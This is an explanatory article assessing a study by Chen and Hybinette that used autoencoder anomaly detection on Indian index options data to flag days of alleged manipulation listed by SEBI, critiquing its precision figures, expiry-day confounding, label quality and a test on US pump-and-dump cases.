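Their models used an option's price, its implied volatility (the volatility traders appear to expect, inferred from the price) and the speed at which its delta changed. If someone pushes the index up and then lets it fall, the deltas of options with strikes near the index level should move sharply one way and then back. The main model was an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress ordinary data and reconstruct it. It reconstructs unusual data badly, so a large error suggests an unusual minute,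 and a day with enough such minutes triggers an alert.

Chen and Hybinette trained the models on 2022, which contained none of SEBI's days, and used eight listed days in 2023 to set the alert thresholds. They then tested the models on 209 trading days in 2024, ten of them on SEBI's list. Precision is the share of alerts that fell on a listed day, and it ranged from 19% to 27% across seven models. The table shows three of them, with a simple rule added for comparison:

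| Method | Listed days flagged | Total alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 10 of 10 | 41 | 24% |
| Autoencoder that also uses the order of events | 9 of 10 | 47 | 19% |
| Separate autoencoders for different market conditions | 7 of 10 | 26 | 27% |
| Flag every expiry day (rough estimate) | 10 of 10 | About 42 | About 24% |

Picking days at random would give a precision of about 5%, so the models clearly did better than chance, but they may have just detected expiry days. SEBI's listed days were expiry days, and weekly options expire on about one trading day in five, so flagging every expiry day would have done about as well as the autoencoder. Delta also changes quickly near expiry without any manipulation, as Chen and Hybinette point out.

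The study compared the ten listed days with ten unlisted days that had similar volatility, the same weekday and the same time to expiry, and delta still behaved differently on the listed days. However, the comparison days all came from days the model had not flagged, which would tend to produce a difference anyway. A fairer test would check whether the model can pick out the listed days from all the expiry days.

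The 2024 data may not have been entirely new to them either. They set the thresholds before looking at that year's labels, but they had apparently tested an earlier version of the models on the same split of years.

The labels may be wrong for both listed and unlisted days. SEBI never declared the unlisted days free of manipulation. It picked days by Jane Street's profits, so its list would leave out days with the same pattern but a smaller profit, as well as manipulation by anyone else. The listed days rest on an interim order that Jane Street disputes. Chen and Hybinette call their precision a floor, but that holds only if all ten listed days involved manipulation. The autoencoder's precision would fall to 20% if SEBI withdrew two of those days, and would rise to 37% if five of its 31 other alerts were manipulation.

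Chen and Hybinette suggest that some of those 31 alerts may be undiscovered cases, because the three inputs contributed to them in much the same proportions as on listed days. The average similarity was 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, a high score is easy to get with only three inputs, and even an alert to which all three contributed equally would score about 0.96 against the average alert. The two highest-scoring unlisted days were 4 and 5 June 2024, when India's general election results moved the market.

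They also tried the approach on two thinly traded US stocks from an SEC complaint about rapid pump-and-dump trading. The speed of price changes was nearly useless for picking out the alleged days. A score for a quick rise followed by a quick fall did better, ranking an alleged day above another day 91% of the time for one stock and 81% for the other. The allegations do not involve a linked market, so these cases test only whether a model can recognise the price pattern of a pump-and-dump.

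Trading that holds a price steady does not produce this pattern. Several models failed to flag 10 July 2024, the day of the alleged closing-hour sales, when the index barely moved. SEBI's case for that day depends on records that identify traders, whereas public prices don't show who sold or what option position the seller held.
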